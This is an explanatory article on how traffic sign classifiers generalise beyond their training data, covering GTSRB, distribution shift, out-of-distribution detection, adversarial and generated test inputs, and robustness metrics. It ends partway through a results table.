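# Out-of-distribution generalisation of traffic sign classifiers and its testing with adversarial and generated inputs

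## Traffic sign classifiers and what it means to generalise beyond the training data

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the task of finding road signs in a camera image and naming the class of each one, such as 50 km/h limit, stop or roadworks. A classifier does the naming, and it is usually a neural network trained on thousands of labelled photographs. In the European Union, TSR feeds intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the posted limit. *EU publishes regulatory specifications for Intelligent Speed Assistance technology*, a notice from CLEPA, the association of European automotive suppliers, describes systems that use cameras and map data, and gives 2024 as the date by which every new car sold in the EU needs one. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the test procedures for approving these systems.

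A traffic sign classifier can correctly identify more than 99% of signs in images similar to its training data and still fail on signs that look different because they are covered in snow, come from another country, or carry a sticker designed to cause an error. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means classifying such signs correctly too.

### From the camera to the dashboard

A car's camera records a roadside 50 km/h sign as a small patch of pixels that grows as the car approaches. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) documented every step that follows in Edge-TSR, a system they built for Indian roads and ran on a small dashboard computer.

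In every third video frame, a detector network draws a box around anything that looks like a sign, without deciding which sign it is. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame so that the system treats them as one object. The system discards boxes smaller than 15 by 15 pixels, widens the others by a fifth on each side, cuts out that piece of the frame (the crop) and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The classifier then identifies the sign in the crop.

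For the inside of a classifier, a smaller example is easier to follow. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lays out one for German signs that takes a crop of 32 by 32 pixels. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture to pick out edges and shapes, turn the crop into 2,048 numbers. Two further layers reduce these to 128 and then to 43, one score for each class of sign. The softmax function converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_{43}$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

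$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{43} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier chooses the class with the largest $p_k$, and people usually read that $p_k$ as its confidence. The 43 scores add up to one whatever the picture shows, and the classifier assigns even a crop of a pizza advertisement to one of the 43 sign classes.

Edge-TSR keeps the classifier's last five answers for each tracked sign and locks a label once it has appeared at least three times with a mean confidence above 0.6. Another label can then replace it only by taking three of the five places with higher confidence. On video of dense city traffic, this voting step raised the share of signs that the system both found and named correctly from 64.75% to 75.33%. Voting therefore keeps isolated classifier errors from reaching the dashboard, but it also locks in errors that persist across frames.

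### GTSRB and the record accuracies

Most research on generalisation skips the detector and the voting and tests the classifier alone, on ready-made crops. The standard dataset is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues made it from about ten hours of daytime video they recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010, as they describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). Each drive past a sign yields a run of frames, which they call a track. They started with 144,769 labelled pictures of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. They dropped every track with fewer than 30 pictures and every class with fewer than nine tracks, then took 30 evenly spaced pictures from each remaining track. That left 51,840 pictures in 43 classes. *MicronNet* (2018), a paper on a very compact classifier, reports 39,209 of them for training and 12,630 for testing.

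With thirty pictures per sign, GTSRB holds only about 1,730 different signs, about 420 of them in the test set. Neighbouring frames of one sign are nearly identical, so splitting the pictures at random puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, and the score then partly measures memory. Stallkamp and colleagues avoided this in the official split by assigning whole tracks to one set or the other. The problem returns if a validation set is drawn at random from the official training pictures. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery warned that off-the-shelf tools split at random by default and that the results often raise falsely high expectations.

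The frequency of such leaks is easier to see in a neighbouring field, licence plate recognition. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) found that under one common split of a plate dataset, 46.9% of the test pictures had a duplicate in the training set. Makers of later sign datasets differ in how strictly they separate training and test pictures. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) keeps all pictures of one physical sign on the same side of the split. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhao, Qi and colleagues merged sign pictures from around the world into a dataset of more than a million. They keep each original picture together with its altered copies, but this rule does not by itself keep two frames of the same sign together.

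Stallkamp and colleagues measured human accuracy on GTSRB by giving 32 volunteers batches of 400 test pictures, and the average was 98.84%. They then chose the best of eight candidates to classify the entire test set, and that person reached 99.22%. A committee of convolutional networks from the research institute IDSIA reached 99.46%, and *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) presents it as the only artificial method to outperform humans. The top score on the official leaderboard, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results*, is now 99.71%, and *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (2015) reported 99.81%. With so little left to gain, the task came to look solved. *GLARE* (2022), which introduces a dataset of signs in sun glare, notes that these accuracies are for pictures in which the sign has already been located and cropped.

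The committee made 68 errors, and its second guess was right for over 80% of them. More than 15% of the errors came from a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, in frames so over-exposed that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. People generally have no trouble with that sign, since no other has its shape. The best human made most errors on low-resolution speed limit signs, where the digits blur. The committee and the best human reached nearly the same score with different errors, so a human-level score on GTSRB is a poor reason to expect human-like behaviour when the light changes.

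### Risk on the training distribution and on a shifted one

Write $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct class and $f(x)$ for the classifier's answer. Some process (a camera, a set of roads, a season, rules for keeping and discarding pictures) produces pairs $(x, y)$ with a probability distribution $P$. The risk of the classifier on $P$ is its probability of being wrong on a fresh pair:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\big]$$

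where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if not. The share of errors on a test set estimates this number. For the committee on GTSRB the estimate is 68/12,630, or about 0.54%.

The pictures that the classifier meets later come from some other distribution $Q$, and the risk that matters to a driver is

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\big]$$

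If $Q = P$, a good test score carries over to later data. Ordinary machine learning assumes that training and later data are drawn independently from the same distribution (IID), but Beery concludes that this never holds in the real world. When $Q$ differs from $P$, there is a distribution shift, and a small $R_P(f)$ does not bound $R_Q(f)$ without some further assumption about how the two distributions differ.

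For GTSRB, $P$ covers only German traffic signs filmed by day, with one type of camera, in three months of one year. The selection rules also limit $P$. At 25 frames a second, a track of 30 pictures takes 1.2 seconds, so signs that the car passed more quickly than that are missing.

Systems can perform much worse on raw footage than on images selected from it. Mishra and colleagues tested three published systems on still pictures from an Indian night-time dataset, and then on the raw video from which the stills were chosen. The camera and roads were the same, but the dataset's makers had removed frames with severe glare or blur. The share of signs that the systems found and named correctly fell from 89.7% to 72.9%, from 88.4% to 68.6% and from 83.9% to 63.0%. These figures count missed detections as errors, so the drop is not entirely due to misclassification.

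### Four kinds of shift

With **changed appearance**, the classes and their meanings stay the same but the images look different, for example because a 50 km/h sign has faded, it is night, or a neighbouring country prints its digits in another typeface. This is usually called covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, while the distribution of labels for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same.

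**Changed class frequencies.** Motorways and villages have different mixtures of signs even if each sign looks the same in both places. If $r_k$ is the classifier's error rate on class $k$, the new risk is just a reweighted average:

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_k Q(y = k)\, r_k$$

The accuracy of the random forest (a vote among many decision trees) in the GTSRB competition depended on the mix of signs. It scored 96.14% overall, but 87.50% on signs that end a restriction and 92.08% on triangular danger signs. On a road with equal numbers of these two groups and no other signs, it would score about 89.8%, even if no individual sign looked unusual. Classifiers also learn how often each type of sign appears in the training data. A simple linear classifier in the same competition often mistook other round signs for speed limits, which Stallkamp and colleagues attributed to speed limits making up a third of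 the data.

The same sign can mean different things in different countries. A red ring around the number 50 means 50 km/h in Germany but 50 miles per hour, about 80 km/h, in Britain. The pixels could be identical, so the system has to know which country it is in. Here $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes. Whether this counts as a classifier error depends on what the labels stand for, since a label that means only "red ring with a 50" is correct in both countries. Zhao and colleagues faced this question when they merged their datasets, and matched classes by both drawing and traffic meaning. Beery gives a harder case, in which a self-driving car is behind a truck carrying a load of stop signs and should keep going even though the classifier correctly answers "stop".

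A classifier can meet a sign whose class was absent from its training data, even on the roads where that data was collected. When Stallkamp and colleagues cut 70 classes to the 43 in GTSRB, they left out 27 kinds of sign that their own car had driven past. A classifier with only the 43 GTSRB classes has no correct answer for any of them.

Real pictures often combine several of these changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats a change of category and any other kind of change as two independent axes. A picture of an unfamiliar sign in fog differs from the training data on both.

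### When the right answer is no answer

A faded 50 km/h sign still has a correct label in the classifier's class list. When a sign's class is missing from the list, the best the system can do is detect this and give no label. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish generalisation, which researchers usually test with a fixed list of labels, from OOD detection, which mostly concerns new classes for which the model should make no prediction.

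The simplest detector rejects an image if its largest softmax value falls below a threshold. Each class of traffic sign has a known shape and colour, so a detector can also check whether predictions of these are consistent with the predicted class. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) does this with separate networks for class, shape and colour, trained on GTSRB. A prediction of "stop" with "round" and "blue", for example, would be suspicious. Even the most basic version scores a familiar image higher than an unfamiliar one in more than 86% of random pairs.

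Detecting unfamiliar inputs and generalising to them can conflict over a single picture. If snow covers half of a 50 km/h sign, the system may reject the picture. This looks like successful detection, since the picture is unlike anything in the training set, but it is a failure to generalise because the sign was still legible and the driver got no speed limit.

A result from Mishra and colleagues shows why the aims should be kept separate. Edge-TSR's accuracy was 37% on a separate out-of-distribution video they filmed, against 75% in dense traffic. But the video contains both known signs in unusual shapes or materials and signs of classes absent from training, so the 37% does not show how much of the loss is due to poor generalisation. In one clearer error, the system classified a large decorative blue board as a "direction" sign with 89% confidence, high enough for the voting step to lock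 the label. A stricter threshold would not have helped much. Confidence on correctly classified signs in dense traffic ranged from about 80% to 95%, so a threshold high enough to reject the board would also reject many correct answers.

### Adversarial and generated inputs

Collecting enough rare pictures on the road to test a classifier takes a long time, so researchers also search for difficult pictures or make them.

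An adversarial input is the result of a search, within stated limits, for an input that a classifier gets wrong. In the common version that Beery describes, the search adjusts an image step by step towards a wrong answer, without changing the classifier or altering any pixel by more than a tiny amount. The result looks the same to a person. Other limits allow visible changes to real objects. In one of her examples, a printed sticker next to a banana makes a classifier label the image "toaster".

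A generated input is a picture produced by a renderer or a generative model, whether or not anyone chose it to cause an error. A renderer computes the picture from a description of the scene. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a well-known type of generative model, two networks compete. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones (Amich and Eshete, 2022, *Rethinking Machine Learning Robustness via its Link with the Out-of-Distribution Problem*). After training, the generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a new picture. The word "adversarial" in the name refers to the competition between the networks, not to whether the pictures fool a sign classifier.

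An input can be adversarial without being generated, or generated without being adversarial. If someone collected the 68 test pictures that the committee got wrong into a new test set, they would be adversarial inputs, because the collector had searched the GTSRB test set for errors, but they would still be ordinary photographs. The committee would score 0% on this set and 99.46% on the full one, with no change in the roads or the classifier. A 50 km/h sign that a driving simulator renders at a random distance in random light is generated but not adversarial, because nobody consulted a classifier when making it.

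The 68 photographs also complicate Amich and Eshete's claim that adversarial examples are a special case of the OOD problem. They report that an OOD detector flagged 90% and 87% of the adversarial pictures from two standard methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. That is decent evidence about pixel noise, but it does not cover the 68 photographs, which come from the same ten hours of video as all the others and are unusual only in how someone picked them.

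Let $E$ be the set of all pairs $(x, y)$ that the classifier gets wrong. The risk on the road is $Q(E)$, the probability that the road produces a member of $E$. A successful search for errors proves that $E$ has a member within the limits of the search, but that member may be a picture that no road will ever produce. A failed search shows only that the method used found no errors. Random pictures from a generator $G$ can be used to estimate $G(E)$, which is close to $Q(E)$ only if the generator produces each kind of misclassified picture about as often as the road does and its pictures still show the signs that their labels name.

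Such an error could matter on a real road in two fairly direct ways. Somebody might put the adversarial sticker on an actual sign, so that the same image occurs on the road. Or the artificial error might have the same cause as a natural one. For example, if a search had found that the committee fails when the yellow centre of a right-of-way sign fades to white, it would have found the cause of more than 15% of the committee's errors on real photographs.

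## How the size and the cost of a distribution shift are measured

A new camera that tints every picture slightly green measurably changes the distribution of road sign photographs, but it may not make a classifier less accurate. Researchers therefore measure the size of a shift separately from its effect on the classifier. The size is the distance between the old distribution $P$ and the new distribution $Q$, which depends only on the pictures. The effect is the rise in risk from $R_P(f)$ to $R_Q(f)$, which also depends on the classifier $f$.

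### Distances between two sets of pictures

Comparing pictures pixel by pixel is of little use, since moving a sign slightly to the left changes many pixels and nothing that matters. Researchers instead pass each picture through a network trained earlier on some other task and compare the lists of numbers, called features, that come out. The best-known measure of this kind is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), named after the Inception network, which gives 2,048 features per picture. FID reduces each set to the mean and the covariance matrix of its features. With means $\mu$ and $\nu$ and covariances $A$ and $B$, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, write it as

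$$d_{\text{FID}} = \|\mu-\nu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(A) + \mathrm{Tr}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big((A^{1/2} B A^{1/2})^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, FID reduces to $(\mu-\nu)^2 + (\sigma_P-\sigma_Q)^2$, the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. It therefore grows when the average picture changes and when the new pictures vary more or less than the old ones.

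FID compares only the means and covariances of two distributions, so it does not detect other differences between them. *FLD+* (2024) describes a single bell-shaped distribution and a mixture of four that have the same overall mean and covariance. The FID between them is zero, although the distributions are different.

Small samples also bias FID. The usual estimate puts the sample mean and covariance into the formula, and Chen and colleagues prove that its worst-case bias grows like $d^2/n$ for $d$ features and $n$ pictures. For Inception, $d^2$ is about 4.2 million, while the whole GTSRB test set has 12,630 pictures. Two samples from the same roads will show a positive FID, and a larger one if the samples are smaller. Using equal numbers of pictures does not fully solve this. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists, and constructs cases in which, even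 with equal samples from two distributions, the usual estimate tends to rank the wrong one as closer to a third.

If the bias with $n$ pictures is roughly $a/n$ for some constant $a$, one correction is to compute FID on a third of the $N$ pictures and on the other two thirds, then subtract the first figure from twice the second. The bias terms cancel, because $2\cdot\frac{3a}{2N} - \frac{3a}{N} = 0$. Chen and colleagues developed estimators that remove more of the bias, and at 50,000 generated pictures these came closest to reference values from 300,000. Few sets of shifted sign pictures are close to that size.

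Another option is to keep the Fréchet formula but use features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. A measure called CMMD also uses CLIP features, but replaces the formula with a comparison of how similar pictures are within each set and across the two sets. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated radiology images, recounts experiments by CMMD's makers in which FID scores conflicted with human judgements and even improved when the pictures were distorted, while CMMD behaved consistently. But neither Inception nor CLIP was trained specifically to read road signs, and their features may change more when the background changes than when the number on a sign changes from 50 to 80.

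A different approach is to train a second classifier to predict which set a picture came from. It is trained on part of a mixture of equal numbers of old and new pictures, and its accuracy $a$ is measured on the rest. An accuracy near 50% means that this classifier found no difference between the sets, and 100% means that it identified the source of every test picture. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) bases a score on this idea. It measures the accuracy of predicting the source within each class, averages over classes and subtracts the accuracy of blind guessing. Working within classes is sensible for signs too, because otherwise the classifier could recognise a set of motorway pictures from its mixture of signs alone.

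### Why a large distance need not mean a large loss

The accuracy of the source-guessing network has a direct link to theory. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event, and it is at least $2a-1$. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, quote the classical guarantee

$$|\mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_Q(f)| \le d(P,Q)$$

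where $\mathrm{acc}_P(f) = 1 - R_P(f)$ and $d$ can be the total variation distance. Suppose the network guesses the source correctly 99% of the time, which a faint green tint would allow. The distance is then at least 0.98, and the guarantee permits anything from no loss to a loss of 98 points. It is useful only when the distance is tiny.

The drop in accuracy depends on whether the shift moves pictures towards a wrong class. Mud on a stop sign may change the picture a great deal but leave the octagon intact, whereas a little blur can make an 80 look much like a 60. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports this explanation. It gives every picture a confusion score based on the probabilities that a model assigns to the classes, and finds that shifted datasets contain more high-scoring pictures, on which error rates are higher.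 This accounts for much of the drop in accuracy.

Closeness to the training data is a weaker guide to accuracy. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tests it on radar images with fifty trained instances of a model, comparing each instance's accuracy with the share of test images whose features lie close to the training data. The correlation was significant on only one dataset, where it was at most 0.36. The experiment compares models on a fixed test set, so it does not settle whether accuracy falls further on average when test sets are more distant, but it is evidence against using feature distance to choose the safest classifier.

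### The accuracy gap and what can distort it

The simplest measure of lost performance is the accuracy gap, $\mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_Q(f)$. A classifier $f$ that scores 97% on ordinary pictures ($P$) and 82% on shifted ones ($Q$) has a gap of 15 points. The whole gap can be attributed to the shift only if the two test sets are otherwise comparable.

The ordinary and shifted test sets often differ in their classes. Signs that end a restriction were unusually hard for the random forest in the GTSRB competition, so a foreign test set without them would look easier, whichever country it came from. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, restricted the ordinary test set to the classes it shares with the shifted one. For one set of household objects, this left 113 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard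 collection of labelled photographs. If the shared classes occur at different rates in the two sets, the researcher also has to reweight them.

Differences in image size between datasets can create an accuracy gap even when the signs themselves are equally easy to classify. For example, a hypothetical classifier might get 99% of large crops and 94% of small ones right in every country. If 60% of the German crops are large but only 20% of the foreign ones are, it scores 97% on the German crops and 95% on the foreign ones, and the two-point gap could be mistaken for an effect of country. Size did affect accuracy in the worldwide benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, where a standard network scored 92.6% overall but 87.7% on crops below 30 by 30 pixels. Comparing crops of similar size avoids this problem.

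The accuracy gap also depends on what accuracy is possible on the shifted test set. If snow completely hides a tenth of the signs, nobody should expect a classifier to recover those ten percentage points. Taori and colleagues used natural test sets whose labels people had reviewed thoroughly, so that an ideal classifier would have almost no gap.

### Averages over classes and the worst group

Overall accuracy weights each class by its number of pictures, so high accuracy on common speed limit signs can hide failures on rare warning signs. Class-averaged accuracy weights all classes equally. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, one network scored 92.4% overall and 84.8% averaged over classes, while another scored 92.3% and 88.1%.

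Worst-group accuracy goes further and reports only the lowest score:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{worst}}(f) = \min_{g}\ \mathrm{acc}_{g}(f)$$

The groups $g$ can be classes, countries, kinds of weather or any other labelled attribute. Miller and colleagues scored satellite image classifiers by their performance in the region of the world where they did worst. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which tests networks that outline or locate objects, uses the lowest score across all corruptions at a given strength.

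Worst-class accuracy is arguably the right measure for a safety question, but it is noisy. If a classifier's true accuracy is 95% on each of 43 classes, and each class is tested with 30 independent pictures, there is about an even chance that its worst class will score 83% or less by luck.

### Mean corruption error

Simulated degradations come in many kinds and strengths, and researchers usually want one number for all of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, applied 15 corruptions, such as fog, motion blur and noise, to ImageNet pictures at five strengths each. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at strength $s$, the corruption error is

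$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. A score of 100% means as many errors as AlexNet. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7%.

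Dividing by AlexNet's error rate gives some corruptions more weight than others. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists these rates, which run from 56% under changed brightness to 92% under impulse noise (random specks of colour). One extra point of error therefore adds about 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) replaces AlexNet with a baseline that is always wrong, which turns mCE into a plain average error rate. As a result, two papers can report mCE on different scales.

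A network can also improve its mCE just by being better at everything. Relative corruption error removes this effect by subtracting each network's error on clean pictures before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s}\big(E^{f}_{s,c} - E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

Under impulse noise, ResNet-50's error was about 77% and AlexNet's was 92%. On clean images their errors were 23.9% and 43.5%, so the noise added about 53 percentage points to ResNet-50's error and 49 to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two generations of network. They also found that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict results on larger ones. Sign classifiers often take crops of that size, so a network's published mCE on ImageNet is poor evidence of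 how well it will classify signs in fog.

### Confidence under shift

A classifier that makes more errors in fog is less dangerous if its confidence falls as well. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of all the answers given with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. To measure it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

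$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall into bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ are their accuracy and mean confidence. If fog cuts the accuracy in a bin to 60% while confidence stays at 90%, the bin's calibration error is 30 points. A system such as Edge-TSR, which relies on confidence to lock its labels, would then lock many more wrong ones.

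The usual way to correct a classifier's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides all of its scores by one number $T$ before the softmax. This changes the confidence but never the chosen class. Developers choose $T$ on unshifted pictures, so it may not suit shifted ones. Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that corrections of this kind, made after training, fall short under shift.

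Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new regions. For single models, calibration under shift improved most when they added a small number of unrelated pictures (photographs of textures) to the set used for calibration. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were also better calibrated than those trained from scratch. But better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary pictures. Roschewitz and colleagues also warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins and is unreliable on small test sets. The Brier score does not use bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer written as ones and zeros.

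### The accuracy line and effective robustness

A classifier may do well on shifted pictures only because it is a good classifier in general. To separate general accuracy from robustness to the shift, Miller and colleagues trained and tested thousands of models and plotted each as a point, with ordinary accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. They scaled both axes with the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. On many pairs of test sets, the points fell almost exactly on a line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later reconstruction of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variance, and with simulated fog it explained 99.0%. Longer training, different settings or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line and rarely off it. Miller and colleagues did not fit a line for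 traffic signs.

Taori and colleagues use such a line as a baseline. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is whatever the model achieves beyond that:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_Q(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\big)$$

In an invented example, a classifier is tested on ordinary German signs and on snowy ones. Suppose the results of many standard classifiers already lie on a line where snow divides the odds of a correct answer by ten. If this classifier is right on 97% of the ordinary signs, its odds are 97 to 3, or about 32. Dividing by ten gives odds of about 3.2, which is a predicted accuracy of 76.4% on the snowy signs.

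| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| Shifted accuracy | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy gap | 15.0 points | 6.5 points |
| Shifted accuracy predicted by the line | 76.4% | 95.2% |
| Effective robustness | +5.6 points | −2.2 points |

A carmaker choosing between classifiers A and B should take B, because it classifies more of the snowy signs correctly. A researcher has more reason to study A, because something in its design or training makes it more accurate in snow than its ordinary accuracy would predict, and that might improve a better classifier too.

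Effective robustness can therefore mislead when read alone, so Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in a model's accuracy on shifted data after an intervention. On a test of nearly identical video frames, models trained to resist adversarial noise had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet for one common architecture the average relative robustness was −8.5 points, because the training reduced ordinary accuracy so much that the models also did worse on the shifted frames.

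Among 204 ImageNet models, the main exceptions above the line were trained on much more data, but they gained only about one or two points on the ordinary dataset shifts. The amount of data alone does not seem to explain the gain. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that randomly discarding training pictures lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, while CLIP, which was trained on very different data, lies well above the line.

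### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy does not always closely predict accuracy under shift. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital. The two accuracies were also much less closely related under some simulated corruptions, especially Gaussian noise, than under fog.

The line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy can slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this with handwritten digits whose colour usually matches their label. Colour is then a spurious feature, meaning that it matches the class in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. When some training labels were wrong and the networks fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones, networks with higher ordinary accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. With clean labels, or when training was stopped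 early, the line sloped upwards as usual.

Real datasets can contain such a downward slope hidden within them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for pictures on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, ordinary and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 across models, but on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays the correlation was −0.60. In photographs from a wildlife camera at a new location, the subset included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the pictures left out showed centred animals in daylight, like the training data.

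The subsets come from a search, so a real hospital or road is unlikely to produce exactly that mixture. They are not specific to particular models, because Salaudeen and colleagues chose the pictures with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Picking the most misclassified pictures instead gave a correlation near zero, and picking those furthest from the training data in CLIP's features did not produce the downward slope either. The second result is further evidence that distance and loss are different things. The subsets ranged from about 75% of the X-rays to 6% of a set of sketches.

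Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, go further and conclude that a benchmark is unsuitable for testing whether models rely on spurious features if out-of-distribution accuracy rises closely with in-distribution accuracy, because it lacks the shifts that would make such models less accurate. If German roadworks signs mostly appeared beside orange barriers, for example, a foreign test set with the same barriers would not reveal that a classifier relied on them.

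Test sets selected for their difficulty for one model depart from the line in another way. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and Taori and colleagues found that the line bends sharply at that network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Models with lower ordinary accuracy score near chance on ImageNet-A, and above that point scores rise steeply. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared standard CLIP with versions fine-tuned to resist adversarial noise. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was comparable, but the fine-tuned versions did worse on ImageNet-A and on photographs of objects with misleading words stuck to them.

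### Sampling error on small test sets

Looking at smaller groups exposes hidden failures but leaves fewer pictures in each group. In the example of the invented classifiers, the snowy set might have 20 independent pictures of a rare sign, of which A gets 16 right and B gets 18. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which both Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues use, contains every true accuracy that would not make the observed count too improbable. At the 95% level, it runs from 56% to 94% for A and from 68% to 99% for B, so the 20 pictures do not show which classifier is better on this sign. Even 20 correct answers out of 20 would rule out only error rates above about 14%, using a one-sided 95% limit.

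Effective robustness is especially sensitive to sampling error at the high accuracies typical of sign classifiers. If B's 99.5% was measured on 1,000 ordinary pictures, B made five errors, and the interval for its true ordinary accuracy runs from 98.8% to 99.8%. Across that interval, the line predicts an accuracy in snow of anywhere from 89.5% to 98.4%. B's observed accuracy in snow is 93%, so its effective robustness could be anywhere from +3.5 to −5.4 points, even before counting the uncertainty in the snowy score and in the line itself.

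All these intervals assume independent pictures, but the 30 frames of a GTSRB track show the same physical sign. The 60 test pictures of a rare class therefore show only two signs, and an interval that treats each frame as a separate sign is far too narrow. The same is true of an interval for an attack success rate counted over many frames of one drive. Resampling whole signs, with all their frames, gives a more realistic interval, though two signs are too few for this to work well.

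## Tests on signs from other countries and other datasets

Countries draw the same sign in different ways. *TSCLIP* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows stop signs from China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia with words in local languages, and no-overtaking signs from China and the United States that look unlike those elsewhere. Testing a classifier on signs from countries it wasn't trained on therefore exposes it to a natural distribution shift, using real photographs that people have already labelled.

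### TS-1M and its ten held-out datasets

One of the broadest tests of this kind uses TS-1M, the worldwide dataset that Zhao and colleagues merged from public sources. It has 454 classes, with separate ones for speed limits of 30 and 40 and for "no left turn" and "no right turn". About 975,000 of its 1,267,558 pictures are originals, and the rest are copies that the team rotated, brightened, blurred or otherwise altered.

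In a revision of November 2026, they held out ten target datasets in turn. Nine come from single countries: China, Germany, Iran, Turkey, Poland, Belgium, Russia, Slovenia and the United States. The tenth, MTSD, covers the whole world. For each target $t$ they trained a fresh copy of every network on

$$\mathcal{D}^{(-t)} = \mathcal{D} \setminus (\mathcal{S}_t \cup \mathcal{R}_t)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the full training set, $\mathcal{S}_t$ the pictures from the target dataset and $\mathcal{R}_t$ the pictures from the same region in any other source. When GTSRB is the target, this training includes no German signs at all. For MTSD they could remove only the dataset itself, so pictures of the same countries from other sources stayed in.

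The benchmark compares nineteen networks, of which two are enough to show the main pattern. ResNet50 is a standard convolutional network that learned from ImageNet first. CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, classifies a sign by comparing the picture with a short text for each class ("a photo of a" followed by the class name). It turns the picture into a list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$ and each text into a list $\mathbf{t}_k$, and chooses the class with the largest cosine similarity:

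$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{t}_k) = \frac{\mathbf{z} \cdot \mathbf{t}_k}{\|\mathbf{z}\|\,\|\mathbf{t}_k\|}$$

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned both networks on TS-1M, which means that they continued the training on sign pictures.

| Test | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
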